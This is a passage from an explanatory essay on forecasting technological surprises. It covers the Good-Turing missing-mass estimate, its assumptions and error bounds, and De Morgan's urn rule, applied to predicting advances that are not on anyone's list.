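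Another reply is that Stanford's argument undermines itself. Mizrahi (2016), in *Historical Inductions, Unconceived Alternatives, and Unconceived Objections*, draws a parallel induction from the history of philosophy. Philosophers have regularly failed to think of serious objections to their own positions. If that pattern continues, there are probably serious objections to Stanford's position that nobody has thought of, and so nobody should believe it. Mizrahi later repeated that antirealists who accept Stanford's induction can't escape this absurd result.

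Forecasters can fail to foresee obstacles as well as methods. The companies that promised driverless taxis by 2020 underestimated how long it would take them to handle rare situations. In the example with three known methods, suppose there is a 30% chance that an unforeseen obstacle would stop every method, including those nobody has thought of. The total then falls from 23% to 16%, close to the original 14%. So the possibility of unforeseen factors is mainly a reason to widen a forecast. It supports an earlier date only if unforeseen methods have mattered more than unforeseen obstacles in that field.

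### Kinds of surprise that have happened only once

A forecaster who accepts that something not on their list may turn up still needs to know how likely that is. Bayes' rule doesn't help directly, because it updates a probability the forecaster already has. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (Zabell, 1992) distinguishes an event that a person had judged impossible from one the person had never considered. In the second case, the person has no earlier belief for the new observation to change.

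Statisticians have a method for this situation, the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and which grew out of wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines it as the fraction of a sample made up of things that appear exactly once:

chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen once / all observations

Suppose a historian takes a random sample of 40 surprise advances and sorts them by cause, such as cheaper hardware or a new training method. Exactly six causes appear only once. The estimated chance that the next surprise will have a cause not on the list is 6/40, or 15%.

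*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) gives a simple way to see why the estimate works. Suppose the historian takes one advance out of the sample and checks whether its cause appears among the other 39. It will be missing only if that advance is one of the six whose cause appears only once. If the historian does this for each advance in turn, the one taken out would have been new 6 times in 40. The historian then assumes that the next advance has about the same chance of being new.

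The 15% is the share of surprises that had a new cause, not the chance of a surprise this year. If the chance of a surprise advance this year is 60%, the chance of one with a new cause is about 9%. That 9% covers all unlisted causes together, so if there are a hundred equally likely ones, each has a chance of about 0.09%. The estimate therefore supports expecting something that is on nobody's list, but it gives almost no support to the argument that one particular capability will come because surprises happen.

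Ecologists already expect some surprises. Doak, Estes and colleagues (2008), in *Understanding and predicting ecological dynamics*, surveyed well-established field ecologists about large, unanticipated changes in the numbers of some species that came from processes nobody had suspected. Most had seen at least one during their careers. That makes surprise a normal part of ecology, but the rate is not high, since an ecologist who sees one surprise in thirty years has seen one in about 3% of those years. The survey also doesn't help predict which species will be next.

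The estimate requires independent observations from a distribution that stays the same, like balls drawn from one urn. The history of technology does not meet these conditions, because historians remember striking advances better than dull ones and the causes of progress in 1900 differ from those in 2026. The order of the observations also makes no difference to the estimate, although six new causes in the last ten advances would suggest a more surprising future than six in the first ten.

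The estimate also depends on how the historian sorts the advances. If chess and Go both go under "better game-playing programs", that cause appears twice, but if each has its own heading, each cause appears once. If every advance has its own heading, the estimate is 100%, as with Clarke's list of unexpected inventions, where each item appears once. If they all go under "technology", the estimate is zero. Biologists counting butterflies have an agreed way to tell species apart, but historians of technology have no comparable way to sort advances.

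Even with a perfect sample and agreed headings, 40 observations are too few for a precise estimate. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's worst-case average squared error between 0.608/n and 0.618/n for n observations. With 40 observations, the typical error in that case is about 12 percentage points, nearly as large as the 15% estimate.

More data would shrink this error, but it could still be large relative to the chance being estimated. Mossel and Ohannessian proved that no method can learn the probability of unseen kinds to within a small percentage of its true value for every distribution. In their proof, two distributions can produce identical samples even though the probability of something new is 40% higher in one than in the other, so no formula that uses only the sample can be right about both. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018)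 explains that the Good-Turing estimate does become accurate in percentage terms when there are a great many rare kinds whose frequencies fall off slowly. Nobody has shown that the causes of technological surprise are distributed this way.

An older rule, which the mathematician Augustus De Morgan suggested in 1838, gives a very different answer. It reserves a place for kinds not yet seen. Zabell explains it with an urn that starts with one black ball and one coloured ball for each known kind. After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same colour, or with one of an entirely new colour if the ball drawn was black. With 15 kinds known at the start, the urn holds 56 balls after 40 draws, so the chance of something new is 1/56, or 1.8%. It would be 1.8% even if most of the draws had produced new colours, because the rule ignores how many kinds have appeared only once. Zabell also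 describes a version in which the black ball is more likely to be drawn than any other ball. Someone would have to choose how much more likely, and getting 15% would take a factor of almost ten.

A forecaster can still use these methods to estimate roughly what share of future surprises will be "something not on this list". An estimate anywhere from 2% to 25% might be defensible, but zero would not be. Once somebody has thought of a particular capability, it needs its own probability, with reasons that other people can check.
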